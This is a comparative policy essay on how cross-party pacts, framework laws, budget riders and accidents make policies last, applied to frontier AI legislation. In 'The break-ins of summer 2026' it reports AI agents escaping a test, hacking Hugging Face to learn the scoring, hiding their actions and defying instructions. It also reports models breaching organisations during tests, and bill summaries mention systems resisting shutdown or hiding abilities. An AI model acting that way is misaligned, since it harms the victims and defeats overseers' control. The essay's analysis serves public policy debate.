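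Birthe Rønn Hornbech, a Liberal politician, defended the government's position by arguing that an agreement becomes a problem for democracy if it binds so tightly that a newly elected parliament cannot change anything. Her argument applies to any agreement or law designed to outlast a government. Denmark addresses this problem with its exit rule, which lets voters change the policy but requires a party to announce its intention first. The rule survived the dispute, and during the 2007 campaign the Social Democrats gave explicit notice that they would leave the schools agreement if they won.

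Danish parties have set defence policy through multi-year agreements since 1960, and they recently weakened the veto that a single party can hold over decisions. The Danish Ministry of Defence's *Will and Ability to Take Responsibility* (2023) contains ten parties' agreement to spend about 143 billion kroner from 2024 to 2033. The parties wanted to respond to changes in threats, technology and NATO's demands, and they agreed that no single party could block a decision. They fixed the budget and some principles, including those on conscription and financing. They decide on particular military capabilities later, in partial agreements that need a majority in parliament and a majority of the signatory parties. The signatories meet at least twice a year to check progress.

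### Sweden's energy pact of 2016

Swedish parties have fought over nuclear power since the early 1970s, when the Centre Party broke an enthusiastic consensus in favour of it. A 1980 referendum did not end the dispute. In June 2016 the governing Social Democrats and Greens tried to settle it with the opposition Moderates, Centre Party and Christian Democrats.

Analysgruppen's *The Swedish energy policy agreement of 10 June 2016* (2016) gives the agreement's text in English. The five parties set a goal of 100 percent renewable electricity by 2040 but added that this was not a date for banning nuclear power. Companies could build new reactors at existing sites, up to a total of ten, but could not count on subsidies. The parties also agreed to phase out a tax on reactors over two years from 2017. They planned to have a group of signatories follow up the agreement and to hold a review every four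 years. The text contains no veto, notice period or rule for leaving.

The parties had agreed on wording that each could read in its own way. In *Opinionsstödet för att använda kärnkraften ökar*, Holmberg (2020) interprets the 2040 goal as the end of nuclear power and describes the sentence about bans as a hedge obtained by the more pro-nuclear parties. Of the three parties that stayed out, the Left Party wanted nuclear power to end sooner, while the Liberals and the Sweden Democrats, a radical-right party, did not want it to end at all. Any signatory that defended the compromise therefore faced rivals who could promise pro-nuclear voters more.

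The Christian Democrats began campaigning for nuclear power during the 2018 election, and the Moderates soon joined them. They asked to change "renewable" in the goal to "fossil-free", which would have allowed reactors to run after 2040. The other three parties refused, and in December 2019 the two withdrew, leaving the pact without a majority in the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament. The next month, a vote on closing two reactors at the Ringhals plant went in favour of closure by a single vote, according to the Moderates' critical account of their opponents' record, Moderaterna (2022).

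Public opinion moved in the same direction as the campaign. In the national surveys Holmberg analysed, the share of Swedes who wanted to use nuclear power in the long term rose from 28 percent in 2018 to 37 percent in 2019, while the share who wanted to phase it out fell from 52 to 43 percent. Among Christian Democrat supporters, the share in favour of long-term use rose from 31 to 56 percent over the same period. This pattern is consistent with voters taking cues from their party, but a sample of about 1,700 people includes few supporters of a small party, and some pro-nuclear voters may have switched to the Christian Democrats.

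After the 2022 election, the Moderates, Christian Democrats and Liberals formed a government with the support of the Sweden Democrats. Their joint programme called for new reactors and an inquiry into restarting the two closed ones at Ringhals, according to World Nuclear News' *New Swedish government seeks expansion of nuclear energy*. The four parties also changed the wording that the pact's remaining members had refused to change, as Sohrabi reports in *New government in Sweden impacts the energy sector*. A supplementary agreement, Moderaterna's *Tilläggsöverenskommelse till Tidö* (2023), set out plans to remove the limits of ten reactors and three sites from January 2024.

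The new majority then made its own policy harder to reverse. The first application for state aid for new reactors came in December 2025, according to Regeringskansliet's government slides, *Presentationsbilder från pressträff den 5 februari om nyheter om kärnkraft* (2026). In June 2026 the state decided to become part-owner of Videberg Kraft, which plans to build reactors at Ringhals, as Regeringskansliet's *Nästa stora steg för ny kärnkraft i Sverige* (2026) reports. Days later an official inquiry proposed compensation for nuclear plants that close because of political decisions, according to Regeringskansliet's *Utredning föreslår ny ersättning för kärnkraft som avvecklas till följd av politiska* (2026). A future government could still end nuclear power, but it might have to pay the owners and write off the state's investment.

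The centre-right bloc lost the election of September 2026, which could have reopened the question of nuclear power. But the Centre Party changed sides and joined the Moderates, Christian Democrats and Liberals in a coalition without the Sweden Democrats, according to Fakti's *Kristersson presents government with a female majority*. The four parties agreed in late November to keep the focus on nuclear power, as Cunnane (2026) reports in *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus*. The Centre Party's agreement is notable because in 2019 it had refused to change a single word of the pact for the sake of nuclear power. However, the prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, stayed in office, and the policy has not yet been tested under a government led by the Social Democrats.

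### Why the Swedish pact broke

The lack of an exit rule probably affected the date of the break more than the result. Under Danish rules, the Moderates and Christian Democrats could have given notice before the 2022 election and dropped the pact after it. They would have had to support the old policy for longer, and the vote on Ringhals might not have been close. But even without an exit rule, the limits on new reactors stayed in law until 2024.

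A better explanation is that the Moderates and Christian Democrats found another majority. Holmberg describes a new conservative bloc of these two parties and the Sweden Democrats after 2018, and the Liberals shared its view of nuclear power. Once these four parties could hope to win an election together, the Moderates and Christian Democrats no longer needed the Social Democrats to pass an energy policy. The Danish schools agreement also broke after a new majority made some of its signatories unnecessary, though most Danish governments have lacked such a majority.

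The timing of the benefits probably mattered too. The pro-nuclear parties got the end of the reactor tax almost at once, while the goal they had accepted in return was more than twenty years away. By December 2019 they could leave the agreement without losing what they had gained.

This comparison is an inference, since Pedersen studied only Denmark and Holmberg only Sweden. Holmberg sees no simple explanation. He points out that Sweden settled other questions on which it held referendums, including alcohol prohibition and pension reform.

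### Britain's Climate Change Act

A statute remains in force even if its supporters stop agreeing. A Labour government introduced Britain's Climate Change Act 2008, but the Conservatives had also called for such a law while trying to win over voters who cared about the environment. In October 2008 the House of Commons passed the bill by 463 votes to 3.

The Act originally set a target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 80 percent below their 1990 level by 2050. It also requires ministers to set five-year legal limits on total emissions, called carbon budgets, about twelve years in advance. The budget due by June 2026, for example, covers 2038 to 2042, when other people will almost certainly be in office.

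The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, recommends the level of each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress. Ministers may reject its recommendation but must publish their reasons. They also choose the policies for meeting the budgets, such as taxes on fuel or subsidies for wind farms. The committee can make a failure public but cannot force ministers to adopt a particular remedy.

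Courts can enforce some of the Act's duties, but they can't enforce a pact. Campaign groups twice challenged a Conservative government's plans for meeting the budgets. The High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the plans did not comply with the Act, and ministers had to produce new ones.

The Act survived its first change of government in 2010, when a Conservative-led coalition took office. In June 2019, on the committee's advice, Theresa May's Conservative government raised the target from 80 to 100 percent, usually called net zero. The government did not need a new Act because the existing one lets ministers change the figure by an order that both houses approve. The Commons debated the order for about an hour and a half and approved it without a vote. Critics have since complained that MPs took on an enormous commitment with hardly any discussion of its cost.

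A government can also keep the law but weaken the policies meant to carry it out. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, another Conservative prime minister, kept the 2050 target but postponed a ban on selling new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035.

The consensus between the parties ended in October 2025, when Kemi Badenoch promised that a Conservative government would repeal the Act. She argued that its targets made energy more expensive and harmed the economy. May called the pledge a catastrophic mistake. Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives, already opposed net zero. Like the Swedish signatories, Badenoch was therefore competing for voters with a party that had never accepted the consensus.

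In late 2026 the Act is still in force, but the parties no longer agree on it. Conservative governments kept it from 2010 to 2024 although they had the votes to repeal it for most of that time, which is good evidence of consensus in those years. The Act has survived since October 2025 because Labour has a majority in the Commons, so the Conservatives cannot carry out their pledge to repeal it before the next general election, due by August 2029.

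A law can outlast the consensus behind it because its opponents need a majority to repeal it. Until opponents of the 2008 Act have one, ministers must keep setting budgets and the committee keeps reporting. Companies may invest on the assumption that this will continue, which gives them a reason to oppose repeal. The same inertia kept Sweden's limit on reactors in place for four years after the pact had lost its majority.

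But opponents who win a majority at an election can end this protection. The Act therefore mainly delays a reversal and forces a government that wants to abandon the policy to do so openly.

### A ban that Congress renews every year

The American ban on trials with heritably edited embryos has lasted more than a decade, although each version runs for only one year. Congress first enacted it in December 2015 as a rider to the spending bill that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It covers research in which scientists intentionally create or modify a human embryo to carry a genetic change that the resulting person could pass on to children.

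Anyone who wants to test a new treatment on people must apply to the FDA, and may normally begin after 30 days if the agency does not object. The rider forbids the FDA to spend money on acknowledging an application for a trial of this kind, and the law treats the application as never received. The 30-day period never starts, so the trial cannot legally begin. Scientists may still edit embryos in a laboratory if they do not try to start a pregnancy.

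In May 2019 a House subcommittee, newly under Democratic control, left the clause out of its draft of the next year's bill. The omission drew immediate attention, coming six months after a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. In June the full committee put the clause back. This was stronger evidence of consensus than the routine renewals, because members had to choose whether to keep the ban.

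In most years nobody has to decide whether to keep the ban, because the staff who draft a spending bill usually start from the previous year's text, and the clause stays unless somebody removes it. A member who wants to remove it has to raise a subject that alarms many voters and benefits few. Rejecting the whole bill over one clause at the final vote could shut down part of the government. If Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a temporary bill that extends the old terms, including the riders. Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden all signed bills containing the ban.

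An expiry date normally favours a policy's opponents, because the policy lapses if nobody acts. Attaching the policy to a bill that Congress has to pass every year reverses this advantage. The clause still formally expires each year, but Congress tends to renew it unless someone acts to remove it.

The same habit lets Congress avoid debate. A rider needs no separate hearings or vote, and few members study one clause in a bill that can exceed a thousand pages. The FDA has interpreted the ban as also covering mitochondrial donation. The British Parliament debated that treatment on its own merits in 2015 and allowed it, but Congress has blocked it through a clause that most people associate with designer babies. Few members have had to defend that result, though supporters of the ban may well think it is right.

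### What each device would require for frontier AI

Unlike AI rules, carbon budgets have the advantage of a stable unit of measurement. A tonne of carbon dioxide will warm the atmosphere in 2050 much as it did in 2008. Laws on frontier AI often use the computing power used to train a model as a rough measure of how dangerous it might be, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. A threshold that parties wrote into law in 2026 could exclude dangerous models two years later while still covering harmless ones.

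The Danish defence agreement of 2023 is a better model for an AI pact than the traditional forlig, in which every signatory can veto any change. With such a veto, one party could keep an obsolete threshold in place until the next election. Parties could instead agree on fixed principles, such as outside testing before a company releases a powerful model, and let a majority of signatories adjust the technical details. They would need to meet more than twice a year if models changed substantially between meetings.

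Christiansen opposes putting an expiry date in every forlig, because a fixed date gives organised interests a moment to mobilise against a reform and a shorter commitment may be worth less to the parties. But he sees good reason to reopen agreements in fields where much is changing. Frontier AI is such a field, though its wealthy companies would prepare for every review. Parties could limit that risk by reviewing the threshold often and the principles rarely.

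A pact also needs signatories who expect to need one another again. Parties in Britain and the United States have less reason to expect this, because one party can often govern without the other's help. Pedersen cites research showing that Danish majority governments make considerably fewer agreements than minority governments. British or American parties could avoid Sweden's mistake by spreading the benefits over time. For example, the party that favours pursuit could receive faster permits for data centres in yearly stages, each depending on its continued support for safety testing. It would then have more to lose by leaving early.

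In a framework law, Parliament or Congress would have to set the lasting aim and leave the threshold to a minister or regulator, as South Korea's AI law does with its limit on computing power. An independent adviser could recommend changes and report publicly when ministers ignored them. In Britain the AI Security Institute could supply the evidence, but an adviser that ministers can reorganise or defund at will would have less protection than the Climate Change Committee. Five-year budgets would be far too slow, so the adviser would probably need to review the threshold at least twice a year and be able to propose an urgent change after a major advance.

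A rider could restrict AI companies only where they already need permission. The embryo ban works because a trial without FDA clearance is illegal. No American agency has to approve the training of a frontier model, so a clause that stopped officials from reviewing new models would remove scrutiny without restricting the models. Exports of advanced chips do require licences, and Congress has considered putting chip rules into its annual defence bill, which it also treats as must-pass. Congress could also use a rider to protect an AI testing body by barring the government from spending money to close it.

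All three devices can protect a policy of pursuing a technology as easily as one of restricting it. Sweden is trying to protect nuclear power this way, through part-ownership of a reactor company and a proposed compensation scheme. A government that wanted to protect AI development could take shares in data centres or promise to compensate their owners for later restrictions. If the technology then proved more dangerous than expected, the next government would have to pay to correct the mistake. The harm from a strict limit that proved unnecessary would be harder to see, because those who lost out might never know it.

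Delegation makes a wrong rule easier to correct, but it also means a minister who opposed the law could disable it without repealing it, by setting the threshold so high that no model reached it. Under the Climate Change Act, which guards against a similar move, ministers can change the 2050 target only if climate science or international policy has changed significantly, and only after taking the committee's advice and winning a vote in both houses. An AI law could let the regulator tighten a threshold quickly but require the same steps before anyone relaxed it. Parties that favour pursuing frontier AI would have reason to reject such a rule, and might accept it only if the adviser also had to recommend removing limits that no longer served a purpose.

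## Accidents and public alarm

Pacts and framework laws protect an agreement that parties have already reached. An accident may lead a party to accept, sometimes within days, a policy it has opposed for years. Whether the party still accepts that policy five years later depends largely on what the policy's supporters had prepared before the accident.

### From an accident to a law

In the late 1970s, the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three mostly independent processes. People come to see a condition as a problem, specialists draft and revise proposals, and elections and the public mood change what politicians will consider. Occasionally the three coincide and policy can change quickly. Kingdon called these moments policy windows. He found that proposals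 often predated the problems they ended up addressing, because their supporters had spent years waiting for a chance to use them.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied the accidents and natural disasters that open some of these windows. He called them focusing events and defined them as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of worse harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public learns of the event at about the same time as policymakers. Officials and companies therefore have little time to agree on a reassuring explanation before their critics speak.

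After an accident, legislators who had never thought about the subject have to say something about it. Opposing new rules also becomes riskier, since voters may blame the opponents for the next accident. Legislators look for something to vote for, which gives a large advantage to a bill that specialists have already drafted. Attention later falls, and Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that this is partly because people realise how much they would have to give up to solve the problem.

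The Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in March 1989 followed this sequence closely. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, largely over whether federal law should preempt stricter state laws. After the spill, it passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 with no votes against in either house, and left the state laws in place. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 had less effect on legislation. Regulators tightened safety rules, but the House voted down a moratorium on permits for new reactors. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power were both well organised by then, and each side had its own explanation of the accident.

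A shift lasts only if someone already has a proposal specific enough to enact and whoever controls the legislative timetable brings it to a vote before public attention fades. An agency, an industry or a campaign group must then defend the new policy when few voters are thinking about it. The party that changed its mind also needs a reason not to change back. It may fear losing votes, or a reversal may have become impractical, as eventually happened in Germany.

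### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany's two largest parties, the centre-left Social Democrats (SPD) and the centre-right Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), supported building nuclear power stations in the 1960s and 1970s. The Greens, who entered parliament in 1983, opposed nuclear power from the start. In August 1986, four months after the Chernobyl disaster, an SPD congress voted to end nuclear power within ten years, but the party was in opposition.

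The SPD and Greens took office together in 1998. In June 2000 their government reached an agreement with the electricity companies, and parliament passed it as a law that took effect in April 2002. The law banned new commercial reactors and allowed each of the 19 existing ones to produce a fixed further amount of electricity, calculated from a working life of 32 years. Companies could transfer allowances from older reactors to newer ones. At normal output the last reactor would have closed in the early 2020s. The CDU/CSU and the free-market FDP had no part in the agreement and voted against the law.

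Germany's nuclear phase-out survived the next change of government because the CDU/CSU and SPD, which governed together from 2005 to 2009, could not agree on a replacement. Their coalition agreement recorded that they differed on nuclear power. The CDU/CSU formed a government with the FDP in 2009, and in autumn 2010 that government extended the lives of the seven oldest reactors by eight years and those of the other ten by 14 years. The SPD and Greens promised to undo the extension. Ministers also avoided a vote in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, where they had lost their majority, and several states took them to the Constitutional Court.

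The extension had been in force for about three months when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan on March 11, 2011. Three days later Angela Merkel, the CDU chancellor, suspended the extension. The next day, she and the leaders of the states with nuclear plants agreed to take the seven oldest reactors offline for three months. An eighth was already out of service. On March 27 the CDU lost power in Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed since 1953, to a coalition under the first Green to lead a German state.

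Merkel asked two bodies for advice. The Reactor Safety Commission, mostly technical experts, reported in May that German reactors were better protected than Fukushima's against flooding and loss of power, and gave no technical reason to close them all at once. The Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply had 17 members from the churches, universities, industry and trade unions. Klaus Töpfer, a former CDU environment minister, chaired it with Matthias Kleiner, head of the German Research Foundation.

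The ethics commission's members disagreed about how to judge the risks of nuclear power. Some thought the possible scale of a reactor disaster ruled the technology out altogether, while others wanted to weigh its risks against those of coal and other sources. But both groups concluded that Germany should stop using nuclear power as soon as less risky sources could replace it, and on May 30 the commission recommended doing so within a decade. Unlike the Warnock Committee, which worked for two years on an open question, the German commission had about eight weeks and began after Merkel had already taken reactors offline. It probably did more to give her party a justification and a date for the phase-out than to change her mind.

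On June 30, 2011, the Bundestag, Germany's lower house, voted 513 to 79, with 8 abstentions, to exit nuclear power. The CDU/CSU, FDP, SPD and Greens all supported the exit. Most of the votes against came from the Left Party, which wanted a faster exit. The eight reactors that were offline never restarted, and the law set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022.

### What Fukushima changed

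In Germany, Fukushima mainly ended one side's resistance to a nuclear exit that other parties had already worked out. The SPD and Greens had wanted an exit for 25 years, the 2002 law had set out how to do it, and most polls in 2010 had found more Germans against extending reactor lifetimes than for it. The final closing date in the 2011 law was close to what the 2002 law would have produced. Britain's main parties had no such opposition to nuclear power. The country's chief nuclear inspector reviewed the accident and found no reason to curtail nuclear power, and both Labour and the Conservatives continued to support new reactors.

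The accident still mattered. The CDU/CSU led every government until late 2021, so without Fukushima some version of the extension might well have lasted. The cross-party vote also changed who would take the blame for a reversal. Before 2011 a CDU politician could attack the exit as a Green policy, but afterwards it was Merkel's own policy.

The change of government did little to threaten the exit while the reactors were still running. The CDU/CSU stayed in office for ten years after the vote, and the SPD, which led the next government, had always wanted the exit. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the gas shortage that followed put the exit under pressure. The FDP, by then in coalition with the SPD and Greens, wanted to keep the last three reactors running into 2024, and so did the CDU/CSU in opposition. The SPD chancellor, Olaf Scholz, let them run for another three and a half months,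 and they closed on April 15, 2023. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59 percent of respondents called the exit wrong and 34 percent called it right.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimated that pollution from the coal power that replaced nuclear power caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Defenders of the exit reply that renewable power has grown far more than nuclear power shrank, and that Germany still has no permanent store for its nuclear waste. In the 2025 election, the CDU/CSU promised to examine whether the last reactors could restart, but its coalition agreement with the SPD contained no such plan. The reactors' owners, who were already dismantling the plants, showed no interest. In January 2026 the CDU chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called the exit a serious strategic mistake.

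Both parties that converted in 2011 had therefore changed back within about twelve years, but the policy lasted because the reactors had closed. The quick exit also cost the state money. The Constitutional Court upheld the exit in 2016 but ruled that the state owed some owners compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

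On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in computer systems. More than a thousand agents escaped the test and attacked the company to find answers that would help them finish their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They also tried to hide their actions and told one another that they were breaking their instructions. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, later counted some 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack itself. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during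 badly configured tests.

These incidents only partly fit Birkland's definition. They were sudden and new, and they suggested worse harm to come. But the victims were companies, nobody died, and the public learned of the breaches from the companies involved, days or months after they happened. The incidents had less immediate impact than a ruined reactor or a coast covered in oil. Much of the alarm in Congress came later, in September, when current and former employees of AI companies warned publicly about the dangers of those companies' products.

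Some Republicans reacted at once. Erin Houchin of Indiana said an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". She was quoted in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office announcing the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the largest AI developers. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a separate bill with the Democrat Ted Lieu on the same day, July 23, to ensure companies could shut down their systems. Moran presented it as a matter of stewardship and thought AI should keep advancing, according to Lieu's office.

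Both bills predated the alarm, as Kingdon would have expected. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft dated June 2, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Lieu's text is stamped July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The incident brought the sponsors attention and a reason to move quickly. On August 6 Lieu said that continuing hacks had made his bill more urgent (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Later that month Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked for the FRONTIER Act to include new language on containing AI systems and for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

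### Four bills

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Four of these bills show the range of proposals for frontier models, but none of the four had passed either house by early December.

| Bill and lead sponsors | Which systems | Strongest power | Penalties | Position in early December 2026 |
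|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department tests models; no release for developers that refuse to take part | At least $1 million a day | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025; sponsors seeking a vote |
| FRONTIER Act: Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for bigger developers | Commerce Department can suspend development, release or internal use | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | In the House; Trahan rewriting it |
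| AI Kill Switch Act: Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Computing worth over $100 million, and $500 million in yearly revenue | Homeland Security Department can order a shutdown after an incident | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or could plan to disempower humanity | Permanent ban, and a pause on advanced AI until a new agency has rules | Forced closure of companies; up to 20 years in prison | Introduced in both houses, according to Crowell & Moring |

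Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025, more than nine months before the attack on Hugging Face. Developers would have to give the Energy Department their code, training data or model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) on request. The bill does not set a standard for a model to pass, so a company could take part in the evaluation programme, get a bad result and still release its model. The department would have 360 days to recommend permanent rules, with options for preventing superintelligence that could include nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

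The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed rules. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, its requirements depend on a developer's size. Every developer of a frontier model would have to report serious safety incidents and publish a report on what a new model can do. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit. Once its spending reached $10 billion and its revenue $5 billion, it would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess its models continuously.

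That outside body would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and involves a weapon, a crime committed by an unsupervised model, or a model's escape from control. The Secretary could then suspend work on the model for 45 days by a provisional order or 90 days by a final one, and could renew a final order only with a new finding. The Secretary would have to prove in an expedited hearing that the order was justified.

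A new official in the Commerce Department could raise the law's thresholds by rule, and the summary mentions no power to lower them. An administration that disliked the law could exempt many developers by raising the thresholds, without asking Congress. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a new definition of the covered systems would need Congress's approval to take effect.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies that sell access to their AI systems to keep the means of slowing, suspending or shutting them down, and to report incidents within 15 days. Incidents include a system interfering with a shutdown order, hiding its abilities from monitoring, or pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The Homeland Security Department could order a shutdown after deciding that such an incident had happened. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would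 have to obey the order in the meantime.

The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, the incident that made the bill famous. The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also points out that the bill covers systems that outsiders can use, and OpenAI had not released the model. Lieu could answer that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing inside one. But the exemption for "other structured testing" has no such limit, and OpenAI's lawyers would probably rely on it.

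The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report, because it counts loss of control as an incident and makes large developers report catastrophic risks from internal use. An emergency order is less likely, since the breach itself fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have let the Energy Department test the model beforehand, though its ban applies only to release. The simplest fix would be to amend the Kill Switch Act so that its exemption ends when a system reaches outside its test.

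A much stronger bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and stop advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a way to review models, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published by Sanders's office. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system, and the United States would seek agreements to prevent one from being built anywhere. Sanders's office called the bill "forthcoming legislation" when it announced it on September 3. The law firm Crowell & Moring reported in November that the sponsors had since introduced it, but the firm's account of the definition differs from theirs. The firm lists abilities such as speeding up AI research, entering secure systems without permission and continuing to run after someone tries to shut the system down.

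Hawley, a Republican, had put a similar idea into a bill a year earlier. The bill also defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across most tasks, but adds that it must be able to operate independently and potentially change itself to escape control. Although Hawley proposed studying such systems and Sanders proposed banning them, a shared definition could help a later compromise because the two sides would not have to begin by arguing over terms.

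### The accord and the president

Trump has resisted binding limits throughout. On September 14 he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Roll Call also quotes his claim that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. That is partly true, since laws on computer crime and fraud apply to AI companies. But those laws mostly punish harm after it happens and do not require a company to let outsiders examine a model first.

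On September 29, Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord, which AP describes as voluntary, left open the possibility of later regulation. No court can enforce it, and a company could withdraw or choose a lenient auditor without breaking the law.

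The accord lets worried Republicans act without voting against the president. Speaker Mike Johnson had already said that the companies could police themselves. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax" but also wanted companies to write the first rules, some of which Congress could then turn into law. Britain's voluntary licensing scheme for embryo research led to a statute in a similar way, but it applied the Warnock Committee's definite limit. The AI companies have not accepted a limit clear enough for an auditor to tell whether they had crossed it.

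Trump supports some AI legislation. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to protect children, restrain electricity costs and respect intellectual property, among other things. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told AP that Democrats might benefit from matching their proposals to that list. They could probably pass a bill that way, but none of those subjects deals with losing control of a frontier model.

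### Real agreement or rival bills

The first argument for real agreement is that Congress has passed major laws with votes from both parties after past crises. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that followed the pandemic and the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. In September Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, arguing that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger.

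The proposals also overlap. The FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act and a framework by Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, all require companies to report incidents. Three of the four main bills give a federal department some power to stop a company from releasing or running a model, and Republicans helped write all three. This is a change from the reluctance about formal regulation that Jacobson and colleagues found among Republican state legislators in 2021.

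Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits, saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. Phil Aroneanu of Irreplaceable, a group that wants to halt frontier development, expects opposition to regulation to collapse suddenly. Both are campaigners with reason to sound hopeful, but the German case shows that such a collapse can happen.

The evidence for rivalry is at least as good. Each of the four bills would put a different department in charge, and each sponsor would have to give something up to combine them. Two of the bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make Commerce's emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, while the Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security a shutdown power that could cover the same emergency. Obernolte and Moran are both Republicans, so party loyalty alone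 will not settle which department gets the authority.

The alarm also seems to have helped existing partnerships more than it created new ones. Hawley and Blumenthal, Obernolte and Trahan, and Lieu and Moran had all prepared their bills before the Hugging Face incident became public. Many of the ambitious proposals since then have come from one side. They include the Sanders–Casar bill and a planned bill by Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until guardrails are in place. Hawley's bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy, on liability for hacking by AI agents, is an exception.

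Disagreement over state laws is dividing support for the most developed bill, the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing their own new duties on developers for audits, transparency and incident reports. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends this as a uniform national standard that avoids a patchwork of rules. Trahan's rewrite of November 19 would let stricter state laws stand, removing much of what Obernolte gained from the bargain. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing and audits that would also let states go further. The Oil Pollution Act preserved stricter state rules and still won every vote, but members then had to answer to voters who had seen pictures of an oil-covered coast.

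The House made the problem worse by leaving for a six-week recess in September, when interest was highest. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (September 28, 2026), Congress could plausibly act before the elections only on electricity costs, and only with a fairly weak measure. In early December, AP still found no clear consensus on what a final law would include. So far, alarm has produced fairly wide agreement that companies should report accidents and be able to stop their systems, but much less agreement on who should enforce this.

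### Which bills have the votes

Republican leaders decide what reaches the floor until January 3, 2027. Lieu wants his bill passed before then, but it has not left committee. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported in November that Obernolte also hoped to use the remaining weeks to pass a summer AI bill that would give a testing centre in the Commerce Department $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The president could also block a restriction passed this late without risking an override. If Congress adjourns within ten days of sending him a bill, he can kill it by not signing it.

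With their new majorities, Democrats will be able to pass any of the four bills in the House alone if they stay united, but they will need four Republicans to end debate in the Senate. Hawley would be one of the four on his own bill, and Thune has been working with Klobuchar on another, so four Republican votes for testing or incident reports look attainable. The Sanders–Casar bill will be harder to pass, since its summary names no Republican sponsor and some Democrats may not support it either.

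Overriding a veto would be much harder, since it could take as many as 31 Republicans in the House alone. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors in November. At least three are Democrats, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), so the bill had at most nine declared Republican supporters, counting Obernolte. More Republicans might vote for it than have sponsored it, but those nine would also have to accept Trahan's changes.

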